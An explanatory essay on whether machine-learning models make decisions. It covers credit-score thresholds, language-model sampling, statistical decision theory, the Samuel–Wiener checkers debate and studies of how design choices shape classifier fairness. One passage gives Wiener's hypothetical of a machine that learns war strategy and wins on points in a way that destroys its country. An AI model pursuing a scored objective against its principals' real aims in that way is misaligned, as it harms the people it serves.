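# Do machine-learning models decide, and do their decisions reflect human design choices?

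## What happens when a model is said to decide?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Training on data sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Banks use such models to estimate from a loan application how likely the applicant is to default. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models, which are much larger and produce text one small piece at a time. People commonly say that a model "decided" to refuse a loan or to search the web before answering.

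Some computer scientists object to saying that models "decide". In *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, Hill calls the word professional shorthand that the public takes literally. One example is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Instead of saying that COMPAS "decides" one offender is riskier than another, Hill would say that factors the vendor's staff chose and weighted beforehand give the first offender a higher number. On this view, a program only carries out decisions that people made elsewhere. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a program gets from input to output, which is mostly by arithmetic.

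### Parameters, training and loss

A hypothetical credit model has two inputs, the length of the loan in months and the number of payments the applicant has missed. It multiplies the months by 0.03 and the missed payments by 0.5, adds the results and subtracts 2.6. It then converts the total, z, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a 24-month loan and one missed payment, z is 0.72 + 0.5 − 2.6 = −1.38, and the output is about 0.20, an estimated 20% probability of default. The numbers 0.03, 0.5 and −2.6 are the model's parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters and a far more elaborate formula, but its parameters play the same role.

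An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these numbers. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, describes the usual procedure: people assemble examples that pair an input with a known outcome, and an algorithm fits a function to them by reducing its error. The measure of error is called the loss. A common loss for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For the applicant above, the loss is −ln 0.20 (about 1.61) if they default and −ln 0.80 (about 0.22) if they repay. The algorithm averages the loss over the examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats the process. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed.

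People still choose the data, the fitting procedure, the form of the function and its starting values, and as Buijsman points out, different choices could have produced a different function. A widely used dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes and labels each person a good or bad credit risk. The attributes include the state of the person's checking account, the purpose of the loan, and whether the person is a foreign worker. A model trained on this dataset can use only what those 20 attributes record about an applicant.

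### From a score to a loan

The credit model outputs a score, such as 0.20. The lender needs a decision rule to turn that score into an action, such as granting or refusing credit, though the law on credit scoring does not always separate the score from the decision. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for a popular machine-learning library, compares the score to the chance of rain tomorrow and the decision to whether to take an umbrella.

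The rule follows from what mistakes cost. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000, a default costs 5,000, and a refusal neither earns nor costs anything. If the probability of default is p, the average gain from approving is

1,000 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p = 1,000 − 6,000p

which is above zero only when p is below 1/6, or about 0.167. Lending to the applicant at 0.20 would lose 200 on average, so the rule refuses. Now suppose the lender finds a way to recover more of its money, and a default costs 3,000. The average gain becomes 1,000 − 4,000p, the cut-off moves to 1/4, and the same applicant brings an expected gain of 200. The rule approves the loan. Every parameter of the model is as it was, and so is the score. In general the cut-off is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the cost of a default.

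| Cost of a default | Approve when p is below | Expected result of lending at p = 0.20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/2 | +600 | Approval |
| 3,000 | 1/4 | +200 | Approval |
| 5,000 | 1/6 | −200 | Refusal |

In the last row, the lender turns away someone whom the model rates as 80% likely to repay, so "the model predicted a default" would misdescribe the refusal. Elkan (2001) makes the general point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if one thing were true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may reasonably block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

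The German credit data come with costs in the same ratio of five to one, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses them to show how much the cut-off matters. A model trained on these data was tested on held-back applicants, with a cost of 1 for each good customer refused and 5 for each bad one accepted. With the library's default cut-off of 0.5, the total cost was 232. A search found a better cut-off of 0.02, which reduced the cost to 134 without changing the model's scores.

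The best cut-off the search found, 0.02, is far below the 1/6 that the formula gives. The formula assumes calibrated scores, meaning that about one in five applicants who score 0.20 defaults. The gap suggests that this model's scores were not calibrated, or that there were too few data to determine the cut-off precisely. When the search ran on the same examples used to train the model, it returned 0.28, which the documentation attributes to overfitting (fitting the quirks of particular examples). A comment in the documentation's code also wrongly gives the theoretical cut-off as 1/5, the plain ratio of the two costs, and cites Elkan, whose method gives 1/6. An applicant who scores 0.18 would get a loan with a cut-off of 1/5 but not with 1/6.

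A lender's costs can affect decisions without appearing in the decision rule. Elkan proves that a developer can, in principle, make software with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 act as if it had a different one by changing the mix of training examples. To imitate a cut-off of 1/6, the developer would drop four of every five good customers from the data. That multiplies the odds of default by five, so an applicant whose true odds were one to five comes out at even odds. Elkan advises against the practice because it has little effect on the classifiers that several standard methods produce, and recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards. Where the practice does take effect, the lender's costs are built into the model's parameters, and the decision rule still shows a cut-off of 0.5.

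### From scores to a word

A language model takes in text that software has split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It outputs one score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether to grant a loan, and only two tokens are possible, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1. The software divides e² (about 7.39) and e¹ (about 2.72) by their sum (10.11), which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 and "No" a probability of 0.27. To sample a token, it generates a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Yes" if the number is below 0.73, otherwise "No". It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text to produce the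 next token.

Before softmax, the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the scores become 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 2 the probabilities are closer together, at 0.62 and 0.38. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and software set to "temperature zero" normally just writes that token. In 100 runs of one model on one question, "No" would therefore turn up about 27 times at temperature 1, about 12 times at 0.5, and never at zero. The software makes each draw by comparing the probabilities with a random number, and whether such a draw could count as a choice is open to dispute.

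Like the lender's cut-off, temperature can be changed to alter the output without changing any of the model's parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and the specification of the calculation that uses them. Temperature is a setting outside the model. A system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects them. The paper also places the capacity to act in the system. For example, a game-playing model produces probabilities for the possible moves, and other software makes the move. Similarly, when a language model "calls a tool", it outputs tokens in an agreed format, and a surrounding program reads them and runs the search or sends the email. These are proposed definitions, meant to help regulators assign duties, and other writers draw the boundary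 elsewhere. They are useful for interpreting a claim like "the model decided" because they prompt the reader to ask which part of the system made the difference.

### Where the technical word comes from

Engineers spoke of machine "decisions" long before chatbots existed, and they took the word from statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) starts from a situation in which someone must choose among several actions, and the best choice depends on something unknown. In one example, a factory lot has an unknown proportion of defective units, and an inspector wants to accept the lot if that proportion is below some value p₀ and reject it otherwise. Checking every unit costs too much, so the inspector draws a sample. A "weight function" gives the loss from each action for each possible proportion. In this example, the loss from a wrong action grows with the distance between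 the proportion and p₀. A decision function is a rule that assigns each possible sample either an action or an instruction to sample further. The loan rule has the same structure but uses a score instead of a sample.

Wald also allowed for randomised decision functions, in which the experimenter sets only the probabilities of the actions and a "chance mechanism" then selects one. This is close to how a language model samples tokens.

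A decision function in Wald's sense doesn't have to involve a mind. A printed table that lists an action for each possible sample is as much a decision function as a computer program is. The experimenter has the problem, adopts the rule and bears the loss. This fits Hill's view of who decides, but only because Wald includes an experimenter in the problem from the start. His theory ranks rules by their expected loss, and it gives no way to tell whether a machine could ever take the experimenter's place.

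The vocabulary reached machine learning fairly directly. Wald had recast hypothesis testing as a choice between two actions, a problem that, according to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), researchers now call binary classification. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the ideas from the reading of noisy radar signals during the Second World War to pattern recognition. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as statistical inference, so that results from decision theory would apply. Wilbur Highleyman then proposed replacing the expected loss, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true probabilities, with the average loss over a sample. Training a model means reducing that average, so the "loss" in machine learning also comes from Wald.

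Related terms include "decision boundary" and "decision tree". *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) describes pattern-recognition systems as dividing a space of possible inputs into decision regions, with decision boundaries between them. For the made-up credit model, the space is a graph with months requested on one axis and missed payments on the other, and a cut-off of 1/6 makes the boundary a straight line. Applicants with one missed payment fall on the refusal side if they ask for more than about 16 months, and applicants with none do if they ask for more than about 33. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether the applicant has missed any payments or asked for more than 16 months, in which each answer leads to another question or to a label.

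### Two senses of "latent decision"

The phrase "latent decision" can mean a design choice that people made by default or habit, without weighing the alternatives. One example is the cut-off of 0.5, which scikit-learn hard-codes into its standard prediction function even though, according to its own manual, the value is unsuitable for most uses. Doctors screening for tumours would want a much lower cut-off, because missing a cancer does far more harm than ordering another test. A lender who keeps 0.5 acts as though a default costs no more than a repaid loan earns. If a default costs 5,000 and a repaid loan earns 1,000, that lender will approve an applicant with a 0.40 probability of default and lose 1,400 on average, perhaps without anyone at the firm having discussed the cut-off. Simson, in a thesis on the defaults and choices that make up a machine-learning pipeline, notes that the number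 of possible combinations grows exponentially. Ten independent either-or choices allow 1,024 pipelines. One can look for such decisions in code and documentation, and measure their effect by rerunning the pipeline with a different choice.

"Latent decision" can also mean an internal commitment, a state inside a model that fixes an output before the output appears. Suppose the language model, asked about the loan, writes three paragraphs weighing the application and then "No". Each step of the calculation produces activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. If the activations during the first paragraph already made "No" all but certain, whatever the remaining paragraphs might contain, the model had an internal commitment. Sun and colleagues leave activations out of their definition of a model because they arise afresh with each input and do not persist. Reading the settings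 will therefore not reveal a commitment. Researchers have to measure the activations during a run, then alter them and see whether the answer changes, to show that they fix the answer and do not merely accompany it.

A system can commit internally to an answer without that answer reflecting a human choice, and the reverse is also possible. The made-up credit model may well have a cut-off that nobody thought about, yet it has no internal commitment in any interesting sense, because it does its sum once and writes no text during which an answer could already be fixed. A language model might settle early on an answer that its developers had argued over for months, or on one that none of them foresaw. Finding that the answer was fixed early would not show whose choice it reflected, if anyone's.

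## What would it mean for an output to reflect a designer's choice?

The view that a program only carries out its makers' decisions is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought the engine could not originate anything, and wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People often take her to mean that a machine can do *only* what we order. Turing (1950) points out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that her sentence lacks the word "only", although he had added it himself a few pages earlier.

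Turing answered the stronger claim anyway. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns. Lovelace had no evidence that would have led her to expect this. To the complaint that machines never surprise anyone, Turing replied that they often surprised him, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do. That reply is weak by itself, and he admitted that a critic would credit the surprise to him and not to the machine. His better point was that people who make this complaint assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who types 7,919 × 6,841 into a calculator has in a sense already entered the answer, but hardly anyone would know that it is 54,173,879.

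He also expected the gap to widen once machines could learn. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but still able to predict some of its behaviour.

### A program that beat its author

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used such programs to argue against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that they escaped that person's "completely effective control".

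Samuel replied in *Science* four months later that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out that has not gone in. He wrote that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

Wiener once held a similar view. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as saying in 1952 that the machine's dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. Samuel adds that Wiener's later fears proved largely unjustified, but that is a judgement about how much harm computers did, and it doesn't settle where a learned strategy comes from.

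The checkers program in Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of measurements of the board. Samuel fixed the sign of one measurement, the advantage in pieces, so that it always counted in the program's favour. The version that learned by generalising drew 16 more from a list of 38, and adjusted for itself which ones to use, how much weight each carried, and whether a high value was good or bad.

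After each move, the program compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was too low, it increased the weights of the measurements that had counted in the position's favour. The program practised by playing both sides. One side, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed until Alpha did better, then copied Alpha's. Within 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program was playing better than its author.

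Samuel wrote all of this procedure, but he did not write the weights it produced. His paper describes the correct signs and weights as unknown at the start, and in one series of tests, 13 or 14 games showed that many of the program's initial signs were wrong. The weights did not follow from his rules alone, in the way that the product follows from the two numbers, because the program also learned in games against people, whose moves Samuel did not supply.

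### Four senses of "reflects"

Samuel and Wiener did not disagree much about how the program worked. They disagreed about whether its moves were the programmer's, and a move can reflect a designer's choice in at least four senses:

- Dependence: the output would have been different if the designer had chosen differently.
- Foresight: the designer could have predicted the output.
- Intention: the designer meant the system to produce it.
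- Endorsement: the designer would approve of the output on seeing it.

Samuel's argument is strongest on dependence. In a made-up example, the program chooses between two moves. Move A would leave it one piece ahead but with two fewer possible moves than its opponent. Move B would leave the pieces level and give it three more possible moves than its opponent. If a piece counts 8 and a possible move counts 1, A scores 8 − 2 = 6 and B scores 3, so the program plays A. Reversing the sign of the piece term changes A's score to −8 − 2 = −10 and leaves B's at 3, so the program plays B. Samuel reports that reversing the sign in the actual program makes it play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and that learning then only makes it better at giving them away.

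The move also depends on the learned weights. If the sign is restored and learning raises the weight of a possible move from 1 to 2, A scores 4 and B scores 6, so the program again plays B. Its play also depended on things that nobody chose. During part of one series of tests, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights, which may have changed every later game in the series. A move can also be the same under many different designs. When the rules force a single capture, the program makes it whatever the weights are. To claim that an output depends on a design choice, one has to name the alternative. Researchers who measure such effects in classifiers do this by changing one choice and training again.

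If an output reflects a designer's choice only when the designer could foresee it, Wiener has the stronger case, at least for particular moves. Samuel could predict some general patterns in his program's play. He had set the piece term so that the program tended to trade pieces when ahead and avoid trades when behind, and he had set the relative values of kings and ordinary pieces so that it might swap three men for two kings. But he could not say which move it would make in a given position without doing its calculation. The computer took about 30 seconds over a move, during which it could find, make and score roughly 2,500 moves. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than 40 hours to check one decision. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late to step in.

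However, a program can be unpredictable without learning. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. A person had written every step, yet he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a new number. So the fact that nobody predicted an output is poor evidence that the machine originated it.

Samuel intended the program to win and to play whichever move scored highest, much as a passenger who asks a taxi driver for the fastest route intends the driver to take whichever route that is. It would be odd to say the passenger also intended to go down a street they had never heard of. Samuel blurs this difference when he writes of "subsidiary intentions", because he treats whatever follows from a person's aims by that person's rules as something the person intended. His own program is a counterexample, because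 after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. That failure followed from his rules and defeated his purpose. Wiener gives the example of a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

People can endorse or reject the same output, and they can change their minds. In a well-known game against a human player, Robert Nealey, Samuel's program made a move that commentary on the game praised as a master stroke that made its victory certain. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the same move a terrible blunder, because it weakened the program's back row and gave Nealey the chance to get a king and draw. Someone who trusted the earlier commentary would have endorsed the move, and might well change their mind after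 reading the later one. People can also endorse an output they did nothing to cause. Samuel could have admired a move by a rival's program, but that move would not have reflected any choice of his.

An output that surprised its designer can still come to reflect a design choice if the designer sees the behaviour, can change it, and leaves it alone. Samuel noticed that bad play by an opponent often fooled an early version of his checkers program, so he altered the learning rule. If he had left the rule alone, keeping that weakness would have been a design choice, even though he had never planned it. A developer who keeps a model in service for years therefore has less and less excuse for calling its known behaviours unforeseen.

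Samuel was therefore right about the program's goal and learning rules, which he chose and understood, and Wiener was right about the weights and most of the moves. In the previous section's bank example, a customer who wants a faulty model repaired needs to show only that the bank's choices affect the model's outputs. A customer who accuses the bank of recklessness must also show that the bank foresaw what those choices might do. Anyone who infers the bank's policy from the model's refusals is assuming that the bank intended them.

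### Triggering and structuring causes

Any one output has many causes, and it is easy to credit whichever one suits the argument. The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of causes of behaviour. "Triggering causes" are events that come before an effect and that the effect regularly follows. "Structuring causes" are the events that make a triggering cause produce that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the movement of the cursor, and Dretske counts the hardware and programming as the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that triggers the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is whatever a person did earlier to connect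 the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine.

No one wired Samuel's program to make a particular reply in a particular position. The opponent's move triggers the reply, and the weights determine which reply it is. Each game, in turn, triggered changes in the weights, and Samuel's learning rule determined what those changes were. Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes therefore applies twice. Samuel's work is a structuring cause of how the program learned, and the games, through his rule, are structuring causes of how it played. Turing had noticed these two levels when he asked how a machine's rules could change if they already described everything it would ever do. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

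Whether the designer, the data or the learning process is the structuring cause of a learned behaviour depends on what needs explaining. The program tries to capture pieces and avoid losing them because Samuel fixed a sign. If one measurement ends up with a weight of 8 rather than 2, that is mostly because of the games. An experimenter could check such answers by changing one factor and holding the others fixed, but this is difficult when a program plays itself, because its games depend on its current weights and a new learning rule would also produce new games. A credit model is simpler in this respect, because its developer chooses which records to use and past borrowers determined what those records contain.

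Dretske's larger aim was to show how people's beliefs explain their actions. On his account, a belief explains a movement because past learning gave some internal state control over that movement, and he also makes learning a condition of agency. Ludwig objects that we would explain someone's behaviour by their reasons even if we were convinced they had existed for only five minutes and had no learning history. Similarly, if a typist had entered the checkers program's final weights by hand, it would have played the same moves with a quite different structuring cause. A system's learning history can show who or what shaped its behaviour, but if Ludwig is right, that history cannot also be what gives the system reasons of its own.

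### Two present-day versions

Samuel's position is still popular. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that until artificial general intelligence exists, whatever an AI system produces is "primarily the result of design decisions", among which Rehak counts chance and mistakes. In Rehak's account, people set a system's aims from outside, and when it fails to serve those aims, its manufacturers and operators adjust it as they would any tool. Rehak worries that talk of AI agents draws attention away from the companies and public authorities that build, buy and deploy these systems.

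If errors count as results of design decisions, "result" cannot mean an intended outcome. Rehak's claim has to be that outputs depend on design decisions, and "primarily" requires comparing those decisions with everything else an output depends on, such as the training data and what the user typed. The claim is easy to defend for a fixed credit cut-off but much harder to defend for one sentence in a chatbot's reply. The point about accountability doesn't need this claim, since a company can owe compensation for harm it neither intended nor foresaw.

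Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, concede more to Wiener. They describe AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action. The code of a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers fixes every step. But if a program buys shares in the best company according to criteria in its code, its purchases also depend on market data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie for best, the designers can have the program prompt its user to choose, take the first alphabetically, or pick one at random. Johnson and Verdicchio call such an artefact more autonomous the less human intervention it needs while running. They attribute its unpredictability to what people don't know, such as the state of the market.

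Johnson and Verdicchio also insist that designers set the limits on what a system can do. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may take an unpredictable path, but it will not climb the walls, because it lacks the parts. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from users, but it did not learn to get into anyone's online bank account. This is correct, but the wider the limits are, the less they explain any particular output. The chatbot's design guaranteed that it would produce tweets, and people objected to the content of those tweets. When software carries out commands that a language model writes, the limits include everything those commands can do. Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that more testing or closer observation might have prevented the slurs. That may well be true, but it concerns what the designers should have foreseen and does not show that they programmed the slurs.

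There is a similar gap in their argument that a robot can pull a trigger only if its program contains an instruction to do so. They write that the instruction must have got there "either directly by a programmer, or indirectly by means of machine learning". This leaves open the question Wiener and Samuel were arguing about, which is whether an instruction that arrived through machine learning belongs to the programmer.

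### Determinism and built-in chance

Rehak also argues that AI systems are deterministic, so the same input normally gives the same output. When it doesn't, as with ChatGPT, Rehak says this is because developers built in randomness, which was also their decision. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, since it reaches the same conclusion whether or not the system is deterministic. It depends on an unstated premise that whoever set up the process that produced an output thereby made the decision.

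The premise is doubtful even for simple uses of chance. A designer who has the share-buying program toss a coin between equally good companies has judged that either will do, and would presumably endorse both outcomes. But the language model from the previous section answered a loan question with "Yes" 73% of the time and "No" 27% of the time. Its developers chose to draw answers at random, but they did not choose the result of any one draw, and they might be appalled to learn that a person's loan had depended on one.

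The premise proves too much when applied to people. Suppose a woman refuses a bribe. If human behaviour is deterministic, her refusal follows from her genes, her upbringing and the situation, and she did not choose her genes or her upbringing. If chance events in her brain play some part, she did not choose those either. Her parents, however, deliberately raised her to be honest. The premise therefore implies that the refusal was their decision, or perhaps her grandparents', which few people would accept.

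Samuel anticipated the comparison with people. According to the passage in Today in Science History, he held that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions "are as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to reject both. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, accepted something close to the second. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports their view that a human being is no more or less determinate than a computer, since people are programmed by their genes at birth and by experience after that. Turing was more cautious. He thought that no amount of searching could justify the claim that human behaviour has no complete set of laws. Samuel also left out compatibilism, the view that people can make real decisions even if their actions are as lawful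 as a machine's. A compatibilist can still deny that checkers programs decide anything, but needs a reason other than determinism.

There are better reasons for treating developers differently from parents. Developers choose the objective, can test a model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and can go back to an earlier version if they dislike the result. If a surgeon implanted a craving for gambling in a patient, most people would blame the surgeon for the patient's losses far more readily than they would blame an ordinary gambler's parents, because the surgeon had precise control and used it for a purpose. They would do so although the two gamblers' behaviour may be equally deterministic. Rehak's observation that manufacturers keep adjusting their systems is one of these better reasons, but its strength depends on how much control the manufacturers have. Samuel could make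 his program play give-away checkers by reversing one sign, but he had no similarly simple way to control how it played the ending with two kings against one.

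## How much do design choices change how a classifier treats a person?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. Developers make many choices when they build one, and researchers have measured how much some of those choices matter. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) set out eight questions that developers answer, from what the model is for to how to test it. They conclude that people design models as well as train them, though only indirectly.

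### From a question to a score

Prisons in Catalonia have used a model called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend after release. It uses 43 facts about the person to rate the risk as low, medium or high, and prison staff and judges consider this rating in matters such as parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements for RisCanvi, which meant making most of the usual design choices again.

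Singh and Castillo began with the definition of reoffending. RisCanvi counts people as reoffenders if they return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. COMPAS, the American software, uses re-arrest instead. Someone who is arrested but acquitted therefore counts as a reoffender under COMPAS's definition but not under RisCanvi's. Arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce those differences. Returning to prison is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because courts are slow and some people finish one sentence, then return for a crime they committed before it began. Singh and Castillo wrote rules to exclude such cases and revised them until the results matched the judgement of researchers at the Catalan justice department.

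The definition then restricted the data, because nobody can confirm that a person has stayed out of prison for five years until the five years are over. For releases from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo therefore used only people who had already reoffended. As a result, about 55% of their training examples were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the people released in 2019, on whom they tested the models. Leaving out the 2015 to 2018 releases made the models less accurate.

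A model can respond only to the features (recorded facts) that its developers give it. Of RisCanvi's 43 features, 20 cannot change, such as a person's age at their first crime, and 23 can, such as their level of education. If developers dropped level of education, a prisoner who finished a course would get no credit for it.

The type of model limits what it can learn from the features. Singh and Castillo used models that add up points and allowed no negative points for anything coded as a sign of risk, so progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. Developers can also be wrong about what a type of model will learn. Enni and Assent mention image classifiers that people expected to recognise objects by shape, until experiments showed that the classifiers relied more on texture.

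The next choice is the cut-off. The bank in the first section based its cut-off on the cost of mistakes, but a public programme may have to base its cut-off on its budget. If it can afford to help only 10% of applicants, whether a person gets help depends on the other applicants' scores as well as their own.

Finally, developers choose how to measure a model's performance. RisCanvi correctly classified 71.5% of the people released in 2019. CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and that an outside audit had recommended, correctly classified only 63.6%. But 29% of these people reoffended, so a model that predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 71% of them. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. By that measure, CatBoost scores 70.7% and RisCanvi 55.3%.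 An official's decision to keep or replace RisCanvi would therefore depend on the measure used.

### 61,440 versions of one classifier

Psychologists have found that teams analysing the same data in different but reasonable ways can reach very different results. Some responded with "multiverse analysis", which means running every combination of reasonable choices and reporting all the results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied this method to a classifier to find which design choices most affect its fairness.

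Simson and colleagues' classifier predicted whether people had public health insurance, using US census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year. There are no clear guidelines for building such a model, so a developer would have to make many decisions alone. The researchers picked nine decisions, mostly ones for which developers rarely consider an alternative.

| Decision | Options | Number |
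|---|---|---|
| Features to leave out | None, race, sex, or both | 4 |
| Racial groups to drop from the training data | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" | 5 |
| Putting numerical features on a common scale | Yes or no | 2 |
| Recording age | Exact, in ten-year bands, or in three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
| Recording income | Exact, in $10,000 bands, or in three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
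| Turning ordered categories into numbers | One column for each category, or a single ranked number | 2 |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting or elastic net | 4 |
| Splitting the data into training and test sets | At random, or keeping the same mix of insurance status, race, or both | 4 |
| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or a fixed 10% or 25% of people | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 61,440 combinations, and Simson and colleagues trained and tested a model for each one. Even a mundane choice can affect individuals. With ten-year age bands, for instance, a model cannot distinguish a person of 30 from one of 39 by age, but it can treat a person of 29 differently from both. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping racial groups, but they included this option because researchers do it in practice.

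To measure fairness between racial groups, they used the equalised odds difference, which compares two rates. The true positive rate is the share of insured people whom the model labels as insured, and the false positive rate is the share of uninsured people whom it labels as insured. Suppose that a model gives this label to 80 of 100 insured people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, and to 20 of 100 uninsured people in group A and 10 of 100 in group B. The true positive rates differ by 0.20 and the false positive rates by 0.10, so the equalised odds difference is 0.20, the larger of the two gaps. When there are more than two groups, it is the largest gap in either rate between any pair. A value of 0 means that both rates are the same for every group, and a value of 1 could mean that the model recognises every insured person in one group and none in another.

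Across the 61,440 models, the fairness measure ranged from 0 to 1 and accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The two were only weakly correlated, at 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match, so a developer who chose the most accurate model would learn little about how evenly it treated racial groups. A model that labels everyone as uninsured scores 0 on the fairness measure because its rates are identical for every group, but it is useless. At least one of the 61,440 models did not correctly identify a single insured person.

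Simson and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in fairness came from each decision. How the data was split accounted for 37.5%, and the cut-off for 8.1%. Their combination accounted for another 31.3%, beyond their separate effects. No other decision or combination reached 1%. Leaving race out of the features, which the law sometimes requires, did not by itself have one of the ten largest effects. This is likely partly because other features are often correlated with race, so a model can pick up much of the same information without it.

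The effect of the 10% cut-off on fairness reversed depending on how developers split the data into training and test sets, a step that seems routine. The cut-off gave the least fair models when developers kept the same mix of insurance status in both sets, but the fairest models on average with every other way of splitting the data.

The choice of measure may partly explain why the split mattered so much. There were nine racial groups, and the smallest included about one person in 10,000. If a test set contains a single insured person from that group, the group's true positive rate can only be 0 or 1, depending on one prediction. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five different random seeds and got similar results, so one unlucky split does not explain them. But a few people in a tiny group can produce a very large gap between groups, even if the models treat almost everyone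 else alike.

Simson and colleagues studied one task and claim only that such decisions *can* matter. Their range from 0 to 1 also gives every combination equal weight, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it. Still, a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, so a team could run a similar check on its own classifier with fairly little computation.

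### One model, 28 fairness scores

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept each model the same and changed only how they evaluated it. They either compared all the racial groups separately or compared the white majority with everyone else combined. If a group was missing from the training data, they either kept it in the test data or removed it there too. They tested each model on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions.

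For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the original evaluation and a perfect 0 in another. Simson and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this choice of evaluation "fairness hacking".

Suppose the earlier example also includes a small group C, in which the model recognises only 2 of 10 insured people. The largest gap is now between A and C, at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If the evaluator merges B and C, the model recognises 62 of the 110 insured people in the merged group, or 0.56, and the gap falls to 0.24. The predictions have not changed, and the people in group C are no better off. Choices like this do not change how a model treats anyone, but they can determine whether an organisation uses the model.

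### Weighing one mistake against another

Developers also need some idea of what a good result would be. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems carry values in much the same way as human decisions do, because designing them involves trade-offs. The prison models are a good example. If 1,000 people leave prison and 29% reoffend, as in Singh and Castillo's test, there are 290 reoffenders and 710 others. Applying their error rates to these numbers gives the following mistakes:

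| Method | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 244 | 37 | 281 |
| CatBoost | 35 | 331 | 366 |
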